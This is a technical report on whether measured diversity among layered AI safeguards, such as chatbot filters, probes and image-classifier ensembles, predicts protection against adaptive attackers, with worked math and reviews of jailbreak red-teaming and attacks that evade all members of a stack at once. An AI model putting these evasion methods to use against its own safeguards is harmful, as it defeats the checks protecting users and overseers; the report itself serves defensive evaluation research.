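# Does Measured Diversity Among AI Defenses Survive an Adaptive Attacker?

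## What a diversity score measures, and what an adaptive attacker changes

Defense in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, so that an attack that gets past one must still get past the rest. AI developers rely on it heavily. They may protect a chatbot with a filter on incoming text, a second model that classifies requests as harmful or harmless, and a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity. They may also train several image recognition networks and accept a label only when all of them produce it. Each safeguard is a *member*. Members form a *stack* when an attack succeeds only if it gets past every member, and an *ensemble* when their outputs are averaged or put to a vote to produce a single answer.

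People usually argue for a stack of defenses by multiplying the members' miss rates. Suppose two members each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, and only 1% of attacks get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the calculation to ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, the same as for one technique alone. The paper is about methods for making AI systems safe through training and design, not filters, but the same arithmetic applies to filters, and the result depends almost entirely on whether failures are independent.

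Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, do the same multiplication for a chatbot, with illustrative figures. The model refuses 60% of malicious instructions, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. They then list cases where this calculation fails. A judge model from the same family as the model it judges can be fooled by the same input, and two filters that cannot parse Telugu in Latin script will both fail on it. Long before this, Knight and Leveson had tested the independence assumption in software, using multiple versions of one program, and found that it failed. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites their work as a precedent for its own tests of checks on AI agents.

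A diversity score replaces the assumption of independence with a measurement.

### Counting the errors two members share

Run two members, A and B, on the same N attacks and sort the attacks into four boxes.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | a | b |
| A misses | c | d |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten statistics of how differently classifiers err. Four of them compare members two at a time, and all four come straight from this table:

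$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc} \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{b + c}{N} \qquad \text{double fault} = \frac{d}{N}$$

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The Q-statistic runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when members' errors are independent, positive when members tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when they tend to miss different ones. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of zeros and ones. It always has the same sign as Q and is never larger in absolute value. The disagreement rate is the share of attacks that exactly one member caught. The double-fault rate is the share that both missed, which for a stack of two is the rate at which attacks get through.

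Here are four invented pairs, each facing 1,000 attacks:

| Pair | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Q | Disagreement | Double fault | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Overlapping | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Never together | 60 | 60 | 0 | −1 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Nested | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

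The pairs in the first two rows have equally good members, but the overlapping pair lets through four times as many attacks, and every statistic reflects the difference. The other two rows show that diversity scores can fail to track protection. The overlapping pair and the pair that never errs together have the same disagreement rate, 0.12, though the first lets through 4% of attacks and the second none. The independent pair and the nested pair both let through 1%, yet Q is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. In the nested pair, B misses only 1% on its own, and A catches none of the attacks that B misses. A diversity score therefore can't be read as a measure of protection without the members' individual miss rates.

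With those rates in hand the relation is exact. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it for two members with miss rates p₁ and p₂ that face the same inputs:

$$\text{joint miss rate} = p_1 p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the multiplication argument, and the second corrects for shared errors. For the overlapping pair, 0.01 + 0.33 × 0.09 gives 0.04. The formula comes from the definition of correlation. Phi is the gap between the actual joint miss rate and the independent one, divided by the product of the two members' standard deviations, and solving for the joint rate gives the formula. So on the inputs that produced it, phi restates the joint miss rate in other units, and it becomes a prediction only when somebody applies it to different inputs.

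A second member can still help when phi is positive. In the overlapping pair, B misses 40% of what A missed, instead of the 10% that independence would give, but adding B still cuts the breach rate from 10% to 4%. Phi also cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. In the nested pair, the overlap is as large as the miss rates allow, and phi is still only 0.30. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn for this reason against comparing raw phi across pairs whose members differ in strength.

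Pairwise scores don't measure how often three or more members all miss the same attack. For example, three members might each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, with every pair sharing exactly 10 misses. Each pair then has Q = 0, the value for independent members, regardless of whether the pairs share the same 10 misses. If they do, 1% of attacks get past all three members, ten times the 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 that independence predicts, but if each pair shares a different 10, no attack gets past all three.

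### How loosely diversity tracks accuracy without an attacker

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether any of their ten diversity measures predicts how much a team of classifiers gains from voting. Their experiments had no attacker. They began with artificial teams of three, five or nine classifiers, all about equally accurate and with every pair about equally dependent. For these teams, all ten measures had rank correlations above 0.93 with the gain of a majority vote over the best single member.

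The relation between diversity and accuracy weakened when Kuncheva and Whitaker let some pairs of classifiers be more dependent than others. Across all 563 possible teams of three classifiers that each get 18 of 30 objects right, the rank correlation between average Q and the vote's accuracy was about 0.51 in magnitude. The relation was weaker still on real measurements of breast tissue, where correlations between the diversity measures and the gain from a majority vote ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in magnitude across 14,700 teams of three. They concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value" there, but acknowledged that the gains from voting were small in that experiment and so hard to detect with any statistic. Two more data sets, with teams of nine, gave a similarly weak relation on average.

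One of the 563 teams has an average Q of −0.16, so its members err on different objects more often than expected by chance. Yet its majority vote gets only 17 of 30 objects right, fewer than any member alone. The vote fails on the other 13 because two of the three members are wrong on each. All three are never wrong on the same object, so the team would have made no errors as a stack, where an attack has to beat every member.

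That example also limits how widely the 2003 result applies. Most of its negative findings concern voting, where a diversity score and the team's accuracy measure different things. For a stack of two defenses, the double-fault rate is the failure rate. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten ways of combining classifiers on two data sets and found that only double fault and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs correlated reasonably with the accuracy of a majority vote. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly connected to the team's accuracy. By counting joint misses directly, a defender who runs a stack can therefore avoid much of the trouble Kuncheva and Whitaker found, but must still decide which inputs to count them on.

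### Which inputs go into the table

A safeguard can make two kinds of error, false alarms on benign inputs and misses on attacks. A table of one kind doesn't directly measure the other. Two filters might both reject a chemistry student's question about poisons, and so look nearly identical on ordinary traffic, but miss quite different attacks. They might just as well raise different false alarms and miss the same attacks. For an image classifier, the benign errors are ordinary mislabelings, such as reading a blurred 5 as a 6, and two networks that mislabel different blurred digits won't necessarily resist different manipulations.

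Researchers have often computed diversity scores on benign data, which are easier to obtain. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) chooses defensive ensembles from models trained on the same benign data. It ranks candidate teams by kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, with Q and double fault as alternatives. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) had already reported that a high kappa helps to weed out bad teams but that a low one does not guarantee the best accuracy. *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020) instead computed kappa on adversarial examples made against one target model. Among teams of equal size that shared that target, diversity and accuracy were clearly correlated. The choice of failures used to compute kappa evidently matters a good deal, but these failures came from an attack on a single model,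 not on the team.

The clearest example of this substitution is in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), which studies the many different models that fit one data set about equally well. Its theoretical bound on robustness uses the disagreement between two models on attacked inputs. That disagreement changes with every attack, so the experiments use disagreement on clean data instead. The further a decision tree's pattern of answers was from the best tree's, the more accurate the tree tended to be on the adversarial data. This is evidence that a clean-data score can carry some information about attacks, but it comes from small decision trees, and according to the paper, attacking many diverse models at once takes substantial resources.

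Jonas and Evans (2020) argue in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* that the classical diversity measures do not, in principle, carry over to inputs chosen by an attacker. Those measures, and the experiments that judged their usefulness, assumed that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and an attacker's inputs are not. The US defense research agency DARPA saw a similar gap, saying that "practice has outpaced theory". Its program *Quantifying Ensemble Diversity for Robust Machine Learning*, now complete, looked for diversity metrics that could support formal guarantees under attack.

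### Attackers who search

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give the wrong answer, often so slightly that a person would not notice. For images, the standard method is to use a copy of the network to compute gradients, which show whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error. The attacker shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error, recomputes and repeats, pulling the image back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces this use of gradients to two groups that found it independently in 2013. Text does not vary smoothly the way pixels do, so attackers on chatbots often search in other ways. They may breed a population of prompts and keep the most successful, or have a second language model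 rewrite a prompt after each refusal.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the replies, which may include confidence scores or only a final label. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can also use few queries or none by training a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and sending the results to the real target. This works because adversarial examples often *transfer* from one model to another. In a stack, an input made to fool one member may therefore also fool the next.

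Attackers differ not only in their access but also in whether they respond to the defense. A *static* test set consists of inputs fixed beforehand, such as a published list of attack prompts. An *adaptive* attacker knows or probes the defenses and optimizes inputs against them. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, but an attacker with only query access is also adapting if they keep adjusting a prompt until every filter accepts it. The distinction matters a lot in this field because, by NIST's account, it has a history of publishing defenses that held against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

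Even the simplest adaptation, retrying, changes how useful a diversity score is. Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past both defenses in a diverse pair. An attacker who tries 300 rewordings per request succeeds on about 95% of requests. If the chance per rewording is 4%, as with the overlapping pair, the attacker is four times as likely to succeed on a single try. After 300 tries, though, the attacker succeeds on almost every request against the overlapping pair, so the diverse pair is only slightly better. Real tries are not independent, and for some requests no rewording may work at all, but real attackers also learn from their failures, which this one does not.

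The table of errors records how often, on average, the members fail together on a list of inputs. An attacker needs only one input that defeats them all, and will search for it. Jonas and Evans describe the target as *joint vulnerability*, meaning the regions around an input where all the models give the same wrong answer. If the members' weak regions do not overlap anywhere within the attacker's reach, no search will defeat a stack of them. But a good search may find an overlap so small that a thousand sampled inputs never land in it. A defender cares which situation holds, and a score computed on a sample is poorly suited to telling them apart.

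### Three quantities under one name

Suppose a defender runs an adaptive attack against each member, records which harmful requests each one let through, and correlates the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this experiment tests whether the members fail on the same requests, although it appears to test whether they fail on the same inputs. Each member faces its own version of a request, because the prompt that defeats a text filter is not the one that defeats a classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who went on to measure seven chatbot safeguards, distinguish three quantities that are often all called "diversity".

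*Separately attacked overlap* is the extent to which two members fail on the same harmful requests when each faces prompts optimized against it alone. *Same-input overlap* is the extent to which they fail on the same prompts, and the joint-miss identity applies only to this measure of the three. The *whole-stack breach rate* is the share of attempts that succeed when the attacker optimizes against the assembled stack. A deployed system faces this kind of attack.

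The first two can give opposite results. Suppose one member is a filter that rejects garbled text, the other is a classifier that rejects text with a harmful meaning, and an attacker works on the same ten requests against each alone. Plainly worded prompts beat the filter on eight requests, and garbled prompts beat the classifier on the same eight, so separately attacked overlap is total. When each set of prompts is tried on the other member, the classifier catches the plain ones and the filter catches the garbled ones, so same-input overlap is zero. The reverse can also happen, because searches depend partly on luck. An attack on one member might find winning prompts only for requests one to five, and an attack on the other only for six to ten, even though every one of those prompts would have beaten both members. Separately attacked overlap would then be zero despite total same-input overlap.

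Neither result determines the breach rate of the whole stack. In the filter-and-classifier case, the attacker now needs a prompt that is both fluent and innocent-looking. Such prompts might exist for all eight requests or for none. We can't tell which from the failed swaps, because nobody had optimized those prompts to pass both defenses. In the lucky-search case, a defender who counted the requests on which both members had failed would predict no breaches, but an attacker could breach all ten.

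If members only accept or reject a prompt, anything that passes the stack also passes each member, so a perfect attacker could never do better against the stack than against its strongest member. This constraint is weaker than it looks, because actual attackers run finite, random searches and can miss on one run what they find on another. Many members also do more than accept or reject. One may add a warning to the chatbot's instructions and another may scramble a few characters before the model reads the prompt, so later members receive different input than they did when tested alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that combining separate results can mislead about the assembled stack in either direction.

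Engineering models of redundant components assume a fixed, if unknown, distribution of demands on the system. That assumption doesn't hold here, because an attacker chooses the demands after studying what the defenses have in common. A defender could in principle repair the score by computing same-input overlap on the prompts produced by an attack on the whole stack. But getting those prompts requires running the attack, which already gives the breach rate.

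## Two pairs of detectors with the same diversity score and different attack costs

Even for linear detectors, which are among the simplest defenses in use, a diversity score can barely constrain the cost of an attack. A linear detector multiplies each feature of an input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and flags the input if the total, called its score, is above 0. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for production, a *probe* that screens every exchange with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by reading the model's internal activity. The example below is an illustration made for this report, with only two features so that readers can check it by hand.

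### The cheapest change that evades both

Two detectors have weight vectors w₁ and w₂, each of length 1, and are tested on the same static set of attacks. On each detector, the attacks' scores are normally distributed with mean 1.645 and standard deviation 1. A detector misses any attack that scores 0 or below, which is about 5% of them. If the two scores are also jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are independent, so about 0.25% of attacks get past both detectors, and Q and phi are both 0.

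None of this fixes the angle between the two weight vectors, and the cost of a joint evasion depends on that angle. Write c for its cosine, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The attacker starts from the mean attack, which scores m = 1.645 on both detectors, and pays for the straight-line distance moved. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, call the smallest payment that gets an input through the *minimal adversarial cost*, a term they take from Lowd and Meek. Against one detector alone, the best move is directly against its weight vector, and costs m. To get past both, a change v has to satisfy

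$$w_1 \cdot v \le -m \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_2 \cdot v \le -m$$

Adding the two conditions gives (w₁ + w₂)·v ≤ −2m. A change of length |v| can lower the left side by at most |v| times the length of w₁ + w₂, which is √(2 + 2c). So

$$|v| \ge \frac{2m}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = m\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

A change of exactly this length, pointing directly against w₁ + w₂, lowers each score by m, so the bound is also the cost.

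With c = 0.9, evading both detectors costs 1.69, less than 3% more than evading one. At right angles the cost is 2.33, and with c = −0.9 it is 7.36. The share of directions that lower both scores also shrinks, from 43% for c = 0.9 to 25% at right angles and 7% for c = −0.9, by a formula in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Adam and Speciel, 2020). For real models, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports nearly orthogonal gradients for different image networks, while *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) argues that linear classifiers trained on similar data share a direction that fools them.

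### Building both pairs on one error table

It remains to show that pairs with such different angles can produce the same errors. Let w₁ = (a, b) and w₂ = (a, −b), with a² + b² = 1, so that c = a² − b². Let the test attacks vary independently along the two features, with variances s₁ and s₂. Each score then has variance a²s₁ + b²s₂, and the covariance between the scores is a²s₁ − b²s₂. The example needs a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0, so a²s₁ and b²s₂ must both equal one half. Swapping the squares and the variances gives two solutions:

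| | a² | b² | s₁ | s₂ | Cosine | Both miss | Q | Cost of evading both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned pair | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.526 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.25% | 0 | 1.69 |
| Opposed pair | 0.05 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.526 | −0.9 | 0.25% | 0 | 7.36 |

The two detectors' scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both pairs, so any statistic computed from their verdicts or raw scores comes out the same. A larger test set would not change this.

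The difference comes from how the test attacks vary. In both pairs, lowering the first feature lowers both scores, while changing the second feature lowers one score and raises the other. The smallest change that evades both detectors therefore alters only the first feature. Test attacks on the aligned pair vary little in that feature, with a standard deviation of 0.73, so the required move of 1.69 is 2.33 standard deviations. For the opposed pair, the standard deviation is 3.16, so the required move of 7.36 is also 2.33 standard deviations. The error table in effect measures distance relative to the test set's spread, but an attacker is limited by other measures, such as how visibly an image changes or how much of a harmful request survives the rewording.

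The attacker may also be unable to move in some directions. If the first feature is fixed, an attacker starting from the mean attack cannot evade both detectors in either pair, because every remaining change raises one detector's score as much as it lowers the other's. The attacker can still evade each detector alone, and the error table is still the same.

If the test attacks varied equally in every direction, the two kinds of unit would agree, and the correlation between the scores would be c. With a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, about 3.2% of attacks would get past both members of the aligned pair, giving a Q of 0.98, and practically none would get past the opposed pair. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding rule for a single linear model. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation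 σ in every direction causes errors at rate μ, the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error 0.23 away. But a collection of jailbreak prompts varies mostly in the ways its writers thought to try, which is nothing like even noise.

That makes correlations on such collections hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two separately trained classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Fewer attacks got through when they averaged the probe's score with the better classifier's than when they averaged the two classifiers' scores. They attribute this to the probe's lower rank correlation with that classifier. The lower correlation could mean that the probe and the classifier are hard to evade together, or only that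 these attacks varied in a way that made the two rank them differently. Red-teamers later spent roughly 1,700 hours on a production system that combined a probe and a classifier, and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier system with two classifiers and no probe had yielded five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to yield one or two. The systems also guarded different models, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether low correlation made joint evasion harder.

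### Adding more detectors

For n detectors at right angles to one another, all with margin m, the smallest change that evades all of them is −m(w₁ + … + wₙ), which has length m√n. If ten such detectors make independent errors on the test set, the multiplication argument holds there, and the share of attacks that all ten miss is about one in ten trillion, compared with one in twenty for a single detector. Yet to evade all ten, the attacker needs a change of length 5.20, only about three times the length needed to evade one.

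The gradients in a large stack of detectors can't all strongly oppose one another either. Three detectors cannot all have cosine −0.9 with one another, because the lowest cosine that every pair among n vectors can share is −1/(n − 1). That limit is −0.5 for three detectors and only about −0.11 for ten. Adam and Speciel note that pushing many models' gradients apart pairwise nearly makes them orthogonal, and they expect independently trained models to have orthogonal gradients anyway.

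Finding the joint change is easy if the attacker knows the weights. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, add up the scores of the members that still catch the input and repeatedly step in the direction that lowers the total. For linear members, any local minimum of this sum is a global minimum, so the search approaches a joint evasion whenever one exists within the allowed distance. An attacker who sees only whether the stack flagged an input can also find a change close to the smallest one that works. The inputs that pass a stack of linear detectors form a convex region, so any point on the line between two passing inputs also passes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for such regions the number of queries grows at most as about the fifth power of the number of features. This counts as efficient in theory, but for 1,000 features the bound is around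 10¹⁵ queries.

### When the static miss rate holds

The static figure does hold for an attacker who only draws fresh attacks from the distribution behind the test set, without optimizing them. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 50% chance of success therefore takes ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) draws, which is about 14 against one detector and about 277 against the pair. Adding the second detector multiplies the number of draws needed by about twenty, in line with the multiplication argument, regardless of the angle between the two detectors.

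Few attackers are this passive, and even one who mostly redraws can choose where to start a search. The opposed pair's attack cost of 7.36 is measured from the mean attack. Attacks on that pair vary widely along the first feature, so an attacker can easily find one that is one standard deviation below the mean on that feature. Starting there cuts the cost to 4.20 if the second feature stays at its mean.

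The figure of 277 also assumes the same p for every request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated jailbreak attempts on several chatbots using 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula. The average of that chance over all prompts usually shrank much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few prompts had tiny success rates. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where every prompt eventually worked, leaving none with such low success rates.

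Suppose success rates still average 0.25% but follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 399, so that many are close to 0. The share of requests still unbroken after k draws is then 399/(399 + k). After 277 draws, the attacker has succeeded on 41% of requests, close to the 50% that equal rates would give. After 2,770 draws, 13% of requests remain unbroken, compared with only 0.1% under equal rates.

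### Curved boundaries, text, and stacks that nothing passes

Most detectors are not linear, so the cosine formula applies to them only over distances where their boundaries are nearly flat. Treating the boundary as flat is often a fair approximation for individual image classifiers. Ford and colleagues measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate on each test image, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, its distance was roughly what the linear rule predicts, but the rule can still be far off for a given image. For one panda photo, the rule predicted that the nearest image misclassified as a miniature poodle would be at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label succeeded at 0.024. Two curved boundaries could also meet in a small pocket that can't be predicted from the angle at the starting point.

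One of their results holds for error regions of any shape, not only those with flat boundaries. If noise that is equal in every direction lands in an error region 0.25% of the time, at least half of the noisy inputs lie within 2.81σ of that region. Applied to the inputs that get past a whole stack, this guarantees that an attack exists within a certain distance, though a closer one may also exist.

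An attacker can change text less freely than pixels. A point that evades both detectors may correspond to no sentence, or only to sentences that no longer make a harmful request. Nelson and colleagues raise the same problem for spam, where the attacker has to turn a favorable set of features back into an email. How much such restrictions hinder the attacker depends on which directions they remove. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that an attacker confined to a random k of d dimensions needs a change about √(d/k) times as large against a linear or gently curved classifier, or about ten times as large when only 1% of the dimensions are available.

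Measuring an attack by the number of edits instead of by distance can favor the attacker. Raising a feature pushes each of n detectors' scores up or down, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that if the patterns are random, a set of more than 2ⁿ features should include one that pushes every score the way the attacker wants. Ten detectors have 1,024 possible patterns, and an ordinary vocabulary has far more words than that.

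At c = −1 the formula gives an infinite cost, but the stack flags every input, including harmless ones. When w₂ = −w₁ and both detectors give the mean attack a score of 1.645, their scores add up to 3.29 for every input, so at least one is always positive. More generally, if any number of linear detectors all flag some attack and no direction lowers all their scores, no input passes. Adam and Speciel give a similar warning about an ensemble in which each model always answers with its own fixed class. No attack can fool every model, but the models never agree on a right answer. The opposed pair has a milder form of this problem, because the defender's ordinary traffic has to fit inside a wedge of only 26 degrees, compared with 154 for the aligned pair.

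A defense doesn't have to be impossible to evade if the attacker can make only small changes. With a limit of 3 on the size of the change, an attacker can make the mean attack pass the aligned pair but not the opposed pair. This protection requires the detectors to be stacked, so that every input must pass both. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) study defenders who pick one member at random for each input. If a defender uses the opposed pair this way, a change of 1.645 aimed at either detector succeeds whenever the defender picks that detector. A standard attack on the members' average loss can miss this weakness because it moves in a compromise direction, and a change of 3 in that direction evades neither detector.

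## Weak image defenses in combination, 2017 to 2020

By 2017 researchers had published many defenses for image classifiers, but most had turned out to be weak, so combining several was an obvious next step. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations on neural networks. As in the linear example, they looked for the smallest change that beats every member at once, using only white-box attacks. They drew 100 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits in gray) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), and dropped those that the classifier already got wrong. They measured distortion as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

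### One loss for all the members

For a single network F, the search looks for an altered image x′ that makes this sum small:

$$\text{loss}(x') = \lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \cdot J(F(x'), y^*)$$

The first term is the squared distortion. J is a penalty that shrinks as the network moves toward the wrong label y\*, and c sets how much distortion the attacker will accept to lower it. Against several networks, He and colleagues add up the penalties:

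$$\text{loss}(x') = \lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \sum_j J(F_j(x'), y^*)$$

Each step now follows the combined gradient, so the image drifts toward a place where all the networks give the same wrong answer.

They wrote this loss to attack *specialists+1*, an ensemble by Abbasi and Gagné. One generalist network sorts digits into all ten classes, and twenty specialists each handle only some of them. Each digit has two specialists, one for the digits that a simple attack most often turns it into and one for the rest. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a digit agree on it, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise all the networks vote, and the system flags the image as suspicious if the winner's share of the votes is low. The attacker therefore wants the generalist and the relevant specialists to agree on a wrong digit, and He and colleagues achieved this for every image, with an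 average distortion of 2.50.

That is 81% more than the 1.38 they needed against a single network. The gap probably overstates what the ensemble added, because the 1.38 seems to come from attacks that could succeed with any wrong label, while the attack on the specialists had to produce a randomly chosen one. For the 33 images whose random target was a label that digit is often mistaken for, the average was only 1.86.

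Xu, Evans and Qi had designed *feature squeezing* so that each of its two members would handle changes the other missed. One rounds pixel values to a few levels, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and the squeezed copies, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Xu and colleagues had reported 99.74% accuracy on a mix of clean images and adversarial ones made without regard to the defense.

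Rounding hides the gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. He and colleagues therefore computed the gradient from only the original and smoothed copies, and checked during the search whether the image also got past the full detector. They restarted from random points and kept the successful image with the smallest change. This attack worked for every image.

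| Combination | Images | Distortion with no defense | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to flipping about 23 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white. An attacker has to flip about 15 to beat rounding alone, and only 2 when there is no defense. So feature squeezing made the attack harder, but most of the added difficulty came from rounding. Beating the full combination took only 23% more distortion than beating rounding alone.

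On CIFAR-10, the attack on the combined detector needed less distortion (0.601) than the attack on rounding alone (0.945). An image passes the combined detector only if the classifier gives similar outputs for all the copies, so an image that beats the combination nearly always fools the classifier after rounding too, and would have counted as a success against rounding alone. The distortion needed to beat rounding therefore can't really be much more than 0.601, and the search that arrived at 0.945 must have missed smaller distortions that work. This may be because that search had no smoothed copy to guide it. All the distortions in the table are upper bounds in this sense, since a better search could only lower them.

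The third combination joined detectors that nobody had designed to work together. Gong and colleagues train a second network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues do the same using the classifier's inner layers. Feinman and colleagues estimate how clean images are distributed in the classifier's last hidden layer and flag images that don't fit. Together the three form a stack. Let D_j(x) be positive when detector j objects. The stack's verdict D(x) is then the largest of the three values, and He and colleagues built it into the classifier, which has N classes, as one extra class:

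$$G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_i F(x)_i$$

When any detector flags an input, the multiplier exceeds 1 and the extra class scores higher than every real class. An ordinary attack on G that aims for a wrong real class must therefore also evade all three detectors. The average distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18.

### Does transfer explain the failure?

He et al. attributed the small increase to transfer. To check, they built images to fool one detector at a time and tested them on the other two.

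| Images built against | Fool Gong's | Fool Metzen's | Fool Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Part of the table fits the explanation well. Almost every image that beats Gong's or Metzen's detector also beats Feinman's, so Feinman's adds little to a stack that already has one of the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by Biggio, Fumera and Roli on the extreme case, where members share a property and an attacker who targets it defeats all of them with the effort needed to defeat one.

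The bottom row doesn't fit. An attacker who relied on transfer from Feinman's detector would get past the whole stack at most 18% of the time. The rate would be between 39% and 43% starting from Gong's detector, and between 43% and 51% from Metzen's. Even from the best starting point, transfer alone would fail about half the time, yet a joint search gets past all three detectors with a distortion of 0.18. The rate from Feinman's detector may be low only because that detector is easy to beat. The search returns the nearest image that passes, and such a small change may not be enough to get past the other two.

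Even with zero transfer between its members, the stack would not have required a large distortion to evade. Suppose it had four linear members with boundaries at right angles and equal margins, one standing in for the classifier and three for the detectors. Nothing would transfer between them, yet evading all four would take only √4, or 2, times as much distortion as evading one. He and colleagues measured an increase of about 1.6 times. The comparison is loose because real margins are unequal and real boundaries curve, but an increase that small can occur without high transfer. A defender can infer from a high transfer rate that joint evasion takes little extra distortion, but can't infer from a low rate that it takes a lot.

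Computing a diversity score from such a table would be worse. Suppose a defender pools 100 images built against Gong's detector with 100 built against Metzen's. By the rates above, both detectors miss 94 of them, only Gong's misses 57, and only Metzen's misses 49. No image is caught by both, because each image was built to beat one of the two. Q is therefore −1, as it would be for almost any pair tested this way, however similar the detectors were. Phi is −0.36. These scores would normally suggest that the two defenses compensate for each other very well.

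### Many diverse weak defenses

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, replied that small sets of weak defenses are easy to get around, but that dozens of varied ones need not be. An earlier version was titled *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*. Each member of the ensemble is an ordinary classifier trained on images that have all undergone the same transformation, such as a rotation, a blur, compression or added noise. The system applies every transformation to a new image, each member classifies its own version, and the system takes a majority vote or averages the outputs. Meng and colleagues trained 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They reason that an adversarial change is finely tuned and that each transformation disturbs it in a different way.

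They measured diversity with a score of their own. If S_i is the set of test images that member i labels correctly, then

$$\psi = \min_i |S_i| - \Big|\bigcap_i S_i\Big|$$

ψ is the number of images the worst member gets right, minus the number that every member gets right. It is high when even the worst member is good but the members rarely all succeed on the same image. Meng and colleagues drew five random teams at each size from 2 to 14 members. They found that larger teams tended to have higher ψ, and that the worst of the five teams made fewer errors as team size grew. On one attack, the worst team's error rate fell from 50% to 26%.

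The plot is weaker support for diversity than it looks. Adding a member can never enlarge the set of images that all members get right, so ψ tends to rise with team size almost by construction. The plot would look much the same if extra members helped for a reason other than diversity. The attacked images also appear to come from fixed sets built against the undefended classifier.

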